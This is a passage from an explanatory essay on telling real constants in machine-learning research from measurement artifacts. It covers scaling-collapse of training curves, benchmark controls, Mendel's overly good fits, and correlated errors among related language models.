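The corrected line fitted the open models less well than the original, and Sturb and LawrenceC present 1.5 trillion as evidence that the method is unstable, not as a confident estimate. In reply, Li listed results for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, depending on the scoring and on which open models were used to fit the line. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The July version drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions. But without the penalty, the April data had given 7.6 trillion, and a difference of about three points in the score would lower that to 4.7 trillion.

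Other results held up better. Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, newer ones knew no more of these facts than older ones of the same size, and Sturb and LawrenceC found the same in every check they ran on the first version. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest. Both findings fit the idea that size limits how many facts a model can store, but they don't show how many bits each parameter holds.

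## Training curves that fall on one line after rescaling

In some experiments, a whole curve repeats instead of a single number. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled the training curves of models of different sizes and found that they fell almost exactly on one line. The rescaling guarantees some of this agreement, because it makes every curve end at the same point. Much of the remaining agreement has held up in later tests.

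A *loss curve* plots a model's loss against the compute it has used so far. Larger models train for longer and reach a lower loss, so their raw curves are far apart. To compare them, Qiu and colleagues divided compute by its final value, which gives the fraction of training completed, *x*. They also subtracted *E*, the estimated loss of a perfect predictor, and divided what was left by its final value:

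rescaled loss at *x* = (loss at *x* − *E*) / (final loss − *E*).

At the end of training, *x* is 1 and the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so every curve ends at the point (1, 1).

### What the rescaling forces

Suppose one run's loss exceeds *E* by 8/√*C*, and the run stops at *C* = 100, where the excess is 0.8. Another run's loss exceeds *E* by 20/√*C*, and that run stops at *C* = 10,000, where the excess is 0.2. Rescaling turns both curves into 1/√*x*, because the division removes the 8, the 20 and the lengths of the runs. If a third run's excess falls as *C*<sup>−0.25</sup>, its curve becomes *x*<sup>−0.25</sup> instead.

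| Fraction of training completed | Both runs with exponent 0.5 | Run with exponent 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.00 | 3.16 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Near the end of training, even the curves with different exponents nearly touch after rescaling, so agreement there is weak evidence of a common shape. Agreement in the first half of training is much less likely to result from the rescaling alone.

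In some cases, rescaling alone guarantees that the curves match. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens, from highest to lowest. The score at rank *r* was close to *μ* − *α* log *r*, a straight line against log *r*. When they subtracted each list's mean and divided by its standard deviation, the lists from 1,000 passages fell on nearly the same curve. But this rescaling removes both *μ* and *α*, so it turns any two falling straight lines into the same line. Sorted random numbers from a normal distribution also fit a straight line well. The slope *α* is better evidence of learning, since it was about 0.2 in untrained models and 1.4 to 1.7 in trained ones.

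### Agreement closer than repeated runs

Qiu and colleagues trained Transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the pixels of small images or the text of chess games. They also trained MLPs, a simpler type of network, to reproduce a mathematical function. They trained each model for its estimated compute-optimal length and repeated the runs with different *random seeds*, which set a model's starting weights and, in the image experiments, the order of the data.

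They then compared two measures of spread, both as a share of the average. The *collapse deviation* is the spread of the rescaled curves across all sizes and seeds. The *noise floor* is the spread of the loss above *E* across seeds for one size, without dividing by each run's final loss. With a constant learning rate, the two were about equal for most of training. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of the run, the collapse deviation dropped below the noise floor, in some cases for the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this *supercollapse*.

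It sounds as if a model's size matters less than its seed, but the comparison is uneven. A run that is 3 per cent above average at 90 per cent of training is often still about 3 per cent above average at the end, and dividing by its own final loss cancels the difference. If the noise has the same spread *σ* at both times and a correlation of *ρ*, the spread after division is about

*σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)).

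If the noise at the two times has a correlation of 0.9, dividing each run's loss by its own final loss reduces the spread from *σ* to 0.45*σ*. With a correlation of 0.5 the spread stays at *σ*, and with no correlation it grows to 1.41*σ*. The cancellation of correlated noise lowers the collapse deviation but not the noise floor. Qiu and colleagues point out that dividing by the average final loss for each size, instead of each run's own, would bring the deviation back up to the noise floor. A fairer test of whether size matters would compare the rescaled curves of different sizes with the rescaled curves of one size under different seeds.

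Supercollapse still limits how much size can matter. The deviation includes any difference between sizes, so the average curves typically can't differ by more than the deviation.

The cancellation also explains why a falling learning rate helps. Only noise that enters between a given point and the end of the run survives the division, and a lower learning rate lets in less. Qiu and colleagues predicted that late in training the deviation is proportional to

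√(current learning rate × share of the run's total learning rate still to come).

With a tenth of the run left, this is √(1 × 0.1), or 0.32, for a constant learning rate and √(0.1 × 0.01), or 0.03, for one that falls steadily to zero. The measured deviations followed the formula well across many schedules.

### Why the curves should match

Much of the collapse follows from the formula behind the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, in which the loss above *E* is the sum of a size term, *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup>, and a data term, *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>. With a constant learning rate, a run that is a quarter finished is the same as a complete run on a quarter of the data, so the formula describes the whole curve. At the compute-optimal length, the data term equals α/β times the size term, whatever the size of the model. Writing *r* for α/β, the rescaled loss is

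(*rx*<sup>−β</sup> + 1) / (*r* + 1).

Model size cancels out, so the rescaled curves are all the same. This works only if the amount of data grows at the right rate with model size. In the example below, the loss above *E* is 1/√*N* + 1/√*D* in arbitrary units, and the compute-optimal *D* equals *N*.

| Amount of data | Rescaled loss at 25% of training, *N* = 1 | Rescaled loss at 25% of training, *N* = 100 |
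|---|---|---|
| *D* = *N* (optimal) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| *D* = 10*N* | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| *D* = *N*<sup>1.2</sup> | 1.50 | 1.39 |

When data grows too fast, the larger model's curve is 7.5 per cent too low at this point, though its final loss, measured above *E*, is only 2.7 per cent higher than the best possible for the same compute. The shape of the curve is therefore a more sensitive test than the final loss. But the curves also match in the middle row, where every model trains on ten times the optimal amount of data. Qiu and colleagues prove that the curves still collapse when every model trains for the same multiple of its optimal length. A collapse can therefore support the claim that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as models grow, but it can't show that the ratio is 20.

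Two experiments confirmed that the match can fail. Qiu and colleagues had estimated that the chess models' data should grow as *N*<sup>1.02</sup>. When they used *N*<sup>1.2</sup> instead, the larger models' curves shifted downwards, as in the example. They had trained the MLPs with *μP*, a set of rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rate as a network gets wider. When they gave every width the same learning rate instead, the curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical. They re-estimated *E* for each altered family, so an outdated estimate can't explain the failures. These positive controls are the best evidence that the collapse isn't just a product of the rescaling.

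### The learning-rate schedule

The formula with two terms no longer fits when the learning rate changes during training, yet the curves still collapse. Each schedule produces its own common curve. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which random variation between batches of data adds to the loss:

extra loss ≈ constant × learning rate × gradient noise.

*Gradient noise* is how much the direction of each update varies from batch to batch. They found that its ratio to the loss above *E* depended on the fraction of training completed but hardly at all on model size. Lowering the learning rate at a given point therefore multiplies every model's loss above *E* by about the same factor, so the rescaled curves still fall on one line.

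They tested the model by predicting the curves for new schedules from runs with a constant learning rate. A single constant of 0.21 worked well for image models of different sizes, schedules and training lengths, and 0.26 worked for the MLPs. The theory gives 0.25. The prediction leaves out a smaller term from the theory, and including it sometimes made the fit worse, so the model's success isn't fully explained.

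### How much depends on the irreducible loss

Nobody can measure *E* directly, so Qiu and colleagues estimated it by fitting a power law to the models' final losses. They found that this estimate gave the best collapse, and that values far from it broke the collapse.

A made-up case shows how sensitive the curves are. The true *E* is 2, and a small model's loss ends 1.5 above it, while a large model's ends 0.5 above it. At some point in training, each model's loss above *E* is exactly 1.3 times its final value.

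| Value subtracted | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (correct) | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 2.1 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

An error of 5 per cent in *E* moves the curves 2 to 4 per cent apart. The large model's curve shifts more because that model has less loss left above *E*. A poor estimate of *E* could therefore be enough to prevent a collapse.

The last row is a problem for the theory. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested larger language models and got the best alignment by subtracting nothing. Under the two-term formula, that should have separated the curves. They leave the reason open. Part of the reason may be that leaving *E* in pulls every value towards 1 and makes all differences look smaller. If the loss above *E* for the large model in the example were 1.5 times its final value in one run and 1.4 times in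 another, leaving *E* in would shrink the 7 per cent gap to 2 per cent. Closeness on the plot is therefore a poor way to choose between values of *E*, unless the noise is rescaled in the same way.

### Larger language models

Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, studied language models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. Their curves collapsed when models of different sizes had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same *AdamW timescale*. AdamW is a common training algorithm, and its timescale is roughly the share of the run over which it averages its updates:

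timescale = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total tokens),

where *weight decay* is a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in both tokens per parameter and timescale, and their curves do not collapse.

The team then trained a family of models called Celerity at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. The rescaled curves nearly coincided at 80. At 20 they differed slightly early on, which the team attributes to different warm-up lengths. At 234 the larger models' curves diverged late in training because their loss improved more on the training text than on unseen text.

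The common curve helped the team find a fault in their first attempt to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The smoothed loss did not visibly rise until after 90 per cent of training, but comparison with the 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had begun to diverge near 60 per cent, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error in the code that calculates the loss, which appeared only with certain batch sizes. After the team fixed it and restarted from before the divergence, the run followed the reference curve closely.

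A model's final loss is unknown during training, so the team chose the divisor that best matched the new curve to a smaller model's between 25 and 50 per cent of the run. This forces the two curves to agree in that stretch instead of at the end. The method could detect the divergence at 60 per cent because it fell outside the fitted stretch.

Developers can use the same matching to forecast the final loss and drop poor settings early. Bergsma and colleagues used these forecasts to compare values of weight decay. After 30 per cent of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 10 per cent for a 3.3-billion-parameter one, they could pick a value whose final loss was almost the best. Choosing the run with the lowest loss at that point worked for the larger model but failed for the smaller one. The forecasts were much less accurate for runs with very large batches, whose curves were noisy.

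### Image generators and other collapses

Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Abra*, found a similar collapse in text-to-image models trained at about 200 image tokens per parameter. After the first 15 per cent of training, the deviation between model sizes stayed at or below the noise floor. They conclude that the models are at or near the compute-optimal ratio, but this doesn't follow, because the curves can also collapse for models trained at any constant multiple of that ratio. Their estimate of 200 comes from separate fits to the loss.

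The test was also fairly easy to pass. Chickering and colleagues repeated runs with different seeds only for the three smallest models, with 60, 120 and 250 million parameters, and had already excluded the smallest from their scaling law as an outlier. The loss was also very noisy, and a high noise floor can hide real differences between sizes. In the 250-million-parameter model, variation between batches was four to seven times as large as the improvement over 10,000 steps.

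Other researchers have found collapses with different rescalings. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs of one model under different learning-rate schedules. When the runs had the same effective learning rate, the loss curves of a 1-billion-parameter model differed by an average of 0.002. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) rescales the learning curves of models that see different lengths of context, using two exponents measured separately. Using separately measured exponents is stricter than dividing each curve by its own last value, because it leaves less room to adjust the curves to each other.

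### The range of the evidence

| Work | Models | Parameters | Comparison with repeated seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Transformers for images and chess | about 10 to 80 million | Yes |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Language models | 111 million to 3.9 billion | No |
| Chickering and colleagues | Image generators | 60 million to 2 billion | Up to 250 million |

The evidence for a common shape therefore extends to models with a few billion parameters, but the evidence for supercollapse comes from much smaller ones. Qiu and colleagues mostly varied the width of their networks. When they varied the depth of the chess models, the curves shifted slightly, and the researchers were unsure whether the shift would disappear at larger sizes.

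All three teams trained their Transformers with Adam or its variant AdamW. Bergsma and colleagues also used the training text only once and kept the same mixture throughout. Many developers switch to more selective text near the end of training, which could change the curve's shape for reasons unrelated to model size. Measuring loss on a fixed set of unseen text would avoid part of this problem. On that measure, the curves of four Celerity models trained at 80 tokens per parameter also fell on one line after rescaling, except at the first few checkpoints.

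## How to test whether the number belongs to the instrument

No single check would have settled all the cases so far. The table lists each case under its section heading, with the source of the repeated value and the check that showed whether the value was an artifact.

| Section | Source of the repeated value | Deciding check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error counts that repeat the number in the prompt | Prompt leakage | Calculating the score of a program that only repeats the number | Artifact |
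| Confidence reports and survey answers that hardly vary: confidence | A habit of choosing round numbers | Changing the scale | Artifact, with some signal behind it |
| The same section: surveys | A preference for option A | Shuffling the options | Artifact |
| Model graders that give almost everything the same mark | The judge's favourite marks | Grading solutions known to differ | Artifact, with some signal behind it |
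| Coding benchmarks where the leading models stopped near the same score: SWE-bench | Faulty tests and limited skill | Reading the tests, then testing newer models | Partly an artifact |
| The same section: DROP | Normalization and cut-off answers | Reading the raw answers | Artifact |
| Neural networks that appear to converge on one representation | Layer width, the search for the best layers, and some shared structure | Shuffling the captions | Neighbour overlap held up, the trend in CKA is unsettled |
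| Untrained networks and random rewards that score as well as the real thing: explanations | Simple features that random networks also have | Testing untrained networks | The score doesn't measure what training adds |
| The same section: random rewards | A low starting score and memorized problems | Changing the prompt, then using new problems | Mostly an artifact |
| The rule of twenty training tokens per parameter | The balance between model size and text | New training runs | A constant within limits |
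| Two measured constants for how much a parameter can store | The networks' capacity and the choice of what to count | A second method | Proportional to size, but no single value |
| Training curves that fall on one line after rescaling | A common shape, plus an endpoint fixed by the rescaling | Training with deliberately wrong settings | Real, apart from the endpoint |

A quick calculation or shuffle revealed several of the artifacts, whereas the rule of twenty took hundreds of training runs to establish, so it makes sense to start with the quick checks.

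### Read the raw outputs

A researcher can start by reading a few dozen replies beside their scores and counting how often each score occurs. Blank replies, cut-off replies and a single value that makes up most of the scores all suggest an artifact. Epoch AI found that the open model gpt-oss-120B scored the same at all three levels of reasoning effort when it ran on Amazon's servers. The effort setting was not passed correctly, so the test did not compare three different levels.

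In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), three Qwen3 models each answered 1800 in all 20 attempts at one question, and the grader marked every attempt wrong. Such agreement is a good reason to check the answer key. On another question, the software had extracted 12 from the worked solution as the correct answer, although the solution's final answer is 6.

If the replies are varied and sensible, and the parser reads them correctly, the number is more likely to be a real finding. Comparing models question by question also helps. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of leading models gave different answers to between 16 and 38 per cent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, even when their total scores were close. If two models reach the same total by getting different questions right, a few faulty questions are unlikely to have caused the tie.

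This check can mislead a researcher who reads only the failures. If they fix the parsing errors that lowered the score but miss the ones that raised it, the corrected score will be too high.

### Calculate the score without a model

The next check is to work out what the metric would return for a trivial program that repeats a number from the prompt, always picks A, or answers at random. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) shows why this check matters. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, and defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of different models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, which the paper takes as a sign that the models fail together.

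But both errors in every comparison contain the same outcome. If two programs pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcome, the correlation between their errors is

variance of the outcomes / (variance of the outcomes + variance of the forecasts).

When half the outcomes are yes, their variance is 0.25. Random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.083, so the errors of two random-number generators would have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.333, or 0.75, which is within the reported range. The models may still share biases, but this statistic is poor evidence of them. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove the problem.

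If a trivial program gets the same score, that suggests an artifact. The score is more likely to be a real finding if no such program could come close to it. But someone who tries enough trivial programs will eventually find one that matches by chance, so the program should also predict a second result, such as the score on a different mix of questions. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends publishing the result of the best "impoverished predictor" beside that of an LLM judge, so that readers can see how much the judge adds.

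### Run a null control

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, where agents handle customers' requests. It scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks and 6 per cent on the retail tasks. In some tasks the right response is to refuse, for instance when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The grader mainly checks the final state of the database, which a refusal leaves unchanged, so an agent that never replies can pass these tasks.

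If the repeated value persists when there is nothing to measure, it is probably an artifact, but if it falls to the level expected in that case, it is more likely to be a real finding. The 38 per cent result on τ-bench can't simply be subtracted from every agent's score, because an agent that checks the ticket and properly refuses the refund gets the same mark as one that does nothing.

The type of null control matters too. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) asked judges to compare two empty answers, two answers containing only spaces, and two identical real answers. The combined result for Llama-3.1-8B reversed when the paper separated these cases. Using several kinds of null control is safer than using one, and at least one should look like ordinary input.

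### Run a positive control

The same paper tested judges on pairs of answers with known differences in quality. Each task had five requirements, and the better answer met one to five more of them than the other. The smallest gap at which a judge picks the better answer at least 75 per cent of the time measures how fine a difference the judge can detect.

If the reading stays the same across the gaps, the instrument is at fault. If it moves in the right direction, and moves further for bigger gaps, a tie between real systems is more credible. But a judge that detects only the largest gap can't show that two good answers are equally good.

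A planted difference may also not be a real difference. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* relies on small edits that should reverse the correct verdict and others that should leave it unchanged. Three people checked the edits. If most of them misread an item, a judge that rightly ignores the edit will look insensitive. The readers did not agree enough on two of the five kinds of edit meant to leave the verdict unchanged, because about one in three thought that describing something more precisely changed what the sentence claimed.

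### Change one part of the instrument at a time

A researcher can replace the prompt, parser, grader, scale or harness one at a time, keeping the rest fixed. If the repeated value changes, it depends at least partly on the part replaced. If it stays the same after every replacement, it is more likely to be a real finding. In the applications in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), one or two parts usually accounted for most of the variation. The choice of judge was most often responsible, so the judge is a good part to replace first. For coding agents, the harness is a good place to start. Epoch AI reports that changing it can move the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

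A small test can miss a real change. Epoch AI also tried different prompts and levels of randomness with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few questions, a single run has a standard error of about 3 points, so changing the prompt could shift the score by several points without anyone noticing.

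Rerunning the same set-up doesn't count as a change. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times, which produces a perfect reliability of 1.000 however bad the judge is. The main study therefore used three wordings of the scoring instruction on 210 responses. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined GPT-4.1's answers to GPQA questions in sets of 50 attempts. When at least 80 per cent of the attempts agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

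Adding questions doesn't always help either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) divides a score into parts due to the system, the question, the judge and their combinations. Averaging over more questions shrinks the parts that involve questions. But if a judge favours one system's style, that bias is as large after 50,000 questions as after 500, and only adding other judges can average it out.

Changing one part at a time can also miss two faults that hide each other. If a parser can't read decimals and the software also cuts them off, fixing only one fault leaves the score at zero.

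### Measure with an independent method

A second method might use human graders instead of an LLM judge, or test a skill directly instead of relying on the model's report of it. If the two methods disagree, that suggests an artifact in at least one of them. Agreement supports a finding to the extent that the methods' faults are unrelated (see "What an identical reading can mean").

Disagreement can mislead when the second method is worse than the first. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge research questions, then repeated this with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Their agreement with GPT-4.1 was low, ranging from 0.05 to 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper suggests that the other two judges tended to overuse one label, "still plausible", but notes that this explanation is self-serving and that only human judges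 could settle this. Two sound methods can also disagree because they measure different things, as the two storage constants probably do.

### Test new systems and data

The most resource-intensive check repeats the measurement with models and questions that were not used to find the constant. A real constant should stay the same, or change in the way a theory predicted beforehand, while an artifact of the old questions should disappear or take a different value on the new ones.

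New questions may be harder than the old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that a model had memorized the originals. Giving both sets to people would show whether the difficulty changed. If the new questions use the same parser and grader, any fault in those tools will affect the new scores too.

### Agreement that is too close

Sometimes readings agree so well that even a real constant could not explain it. Even a model whose true accuracy never changes will not get the same score on every test, because each test contains a different sample of questions. As with SWE-bench Verified, a true accuracy of 80 per cent on 500 independent questions gives a standard error *σ* of about 1.8 percentage points. Suppose ten such tests, each with its own questions, give seven scores of 80.0 per cent and three of 80.2. Their standard deviation *s* is only about 0.1 point. The chi-square test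 compares this with the expected spread:

*χ*² = (number of tests − 1) × *s*² / *σ*² = 9 × 0.1² / 1.79² ≈ 0.03.

With ordinary sampling error, the average value would be about 9, the number of degrees of freedom, and the chance of a value as low as 0.03 would be roughly one in ten billion.

Agreement this close separates a constant from an artifact, unlike the five equal readings in the Bayesian example in "What an identical reading can mean", which barely helped. Even a perfectly constant ability would produce scores that vary by 1.8 points, and the scores should vary more if the true accuracy differed between tests.

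The calculation fails if the tests share questions. When ten models answer the same 500 questions, an easy or hard selection raises or lowers all their scores, so the scores lie closer together. If their sampling errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected spread is *σ*√(1 − *ρ*). The probability rises to about one in 400,000 with a correlation of 0.9, and to about 3 per cent with 0.99, which is possible for near-copies of one model. A model that always gives the same answers to the same questions will naturally get the same score in all ten runs.

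Rounding can also make scores match. If a paper rounds scores to the nearest 5 points, ten independent scores from a model with 80 per cent accuracy will all appear as 80 about one time in six. Selection can ruin the test as well, because anyone who searches hundreds of scores can find ten that match.

### Fisher and Mendel's peas

The most famous use of this argument concerns Gregor Mendel, who worked out the basic laws of heredity from experiments on peas. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, compared Mendel's counts with the ratios his theory predicts. Chance alone should have given a total chi-square of about 84, but the total was 41.6. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, report that Fisher's figures imply a 7 in 100,000 chance of such a good fit. Their own simulation gave 2 in 100,000.

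Some of the counts even agreed with a mistaken prediction. Mendel expected two thirds of the plants with a dominant trait to carry the recessive one too. He tested each plant by growing ten offspring and looking for the recessive trait. But a carrier has a (3/4)<sup>10</sup>, or 5.6 per cent, chance of producing ten offspring without it. Among 600 plants, the method should have found about 378 carriers instead of 400, but Mendel reported 399. Fisher suspected an assistant "who knew too well what was expected."

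Pires and Branco offer a more innocent explanation, that Mendel may have repeated any experiment whose fit was among the worst 20 per cent and reported only the better result. If so, the chance of a fit as good as his rises to about 34 per cent. Mendel did repeat one experiment with a poor fit but published both results, which counts slightly against the idea, though he also mentioned further experiments without giving their figures.

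Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, argue that two of the experiments may have used the same plants, so Fisher should not have treated them as independent. This can't explain much of the low total by itself, because Fisher compared each count with a theoretical ratio and not with the other counts, so sharing plants would make the total more variable without lowering its average. Ellis and colleagues also re-examined the ratios more broadly and got a total close to expectation, so the dispute continues. However, it looks unlikely that some unusual mechanism in peas keeps the ratios so close to the predictions. According to the review *Mendel*, results that other pea geneticists have published since 1927 count against this explanation.

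Mendel's laws are correct even though his data fit them too well. Too close a fit is a reason to doubt how the data were recorded or selected, but not to reject the law.

### Models with shared ancestry

Results can also repeat because the models are related. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some build new models from older ones. A shared error is then a real property of those models rather than a measurement artifact. It still isn't a general law, because a model with a different history might not make the same error.

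*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, December 2025) presents 1,125 questions based on 43 kinds of research task. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from four different companies, but they tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, every pair of these models had a correlation above 0.8. All four models also made the same mistake on four of the 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. Song and colleagues consider similar training data a plausible cause, but they didn't test it.

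The correlations are weak evidence for that cause, because some tasks are harder than others. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning chemical syntheses and 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, and human chemists might well show a gap too. Identical wrong answers are stronger evidence. If four models choose at random among three wrong options, they all pick the same one one time in 27. But the models would also agree if their shared answer was right and the answer key was wrong.

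*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the effect of accuracy, because a very accurate model makes few real errors, so questions with faulty keys make up a larger share of those it appears to miss. Faulty keys can't plausibly explain why a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A common origin seems likely, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

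To separate shared ancestry from a faulty key, experts can answer the disputed questions without seeing either the key or the models' answers. If they side with the models, the key is wrong. If they side with the key, the models share an error. Past checks have gone both ways:

- For *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university problems, checkers worked through 157 answers on which two Qwen models agreed with each other but not with the key. They confirmed only six errors in the key.
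- Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flagged suspicious questions with a statistical model of question difficulty and model skill. Of the flagged questions, 81 per cent had wrong or subjective answers, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

Song and colleagues' results include a partial check of this kind. GPT-5-pro correctly answered nine of their hardest questions that every other model had missed, so errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain why the other models missed those nine.

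Experts can check the answer key, but they can't rule out an effect from the order of the options. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models 500 MMLU questions four times, moving the right answer to a different letter each time. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors followed the letter rather than the question. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which had answered A in 81 per cent of its replies to the original order. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. A weak pattern remained, but it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives. Removing five other models at random did not make it disappear, but removing Llama-3.2-1B alone did, so the evidence that the pattern comes from shared ancestry is tentative.

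Researchers can also measure how closely models are related and check whether the repeated result weakens among distant relatives. *TokenPrint* (2026), a model-fingerprinting method, gave an average similarity of 0.349 for models with identical training data, 0.248 for successive generations and 0.166 for unrelated models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) provides an exact test of whether a developer trained one model independently of another, but it requires access to one model's training data. If a shared error is just as common among unrelated models as among close relatives, shared ancestry is probably not the cause, and the instrument is worth checking again.
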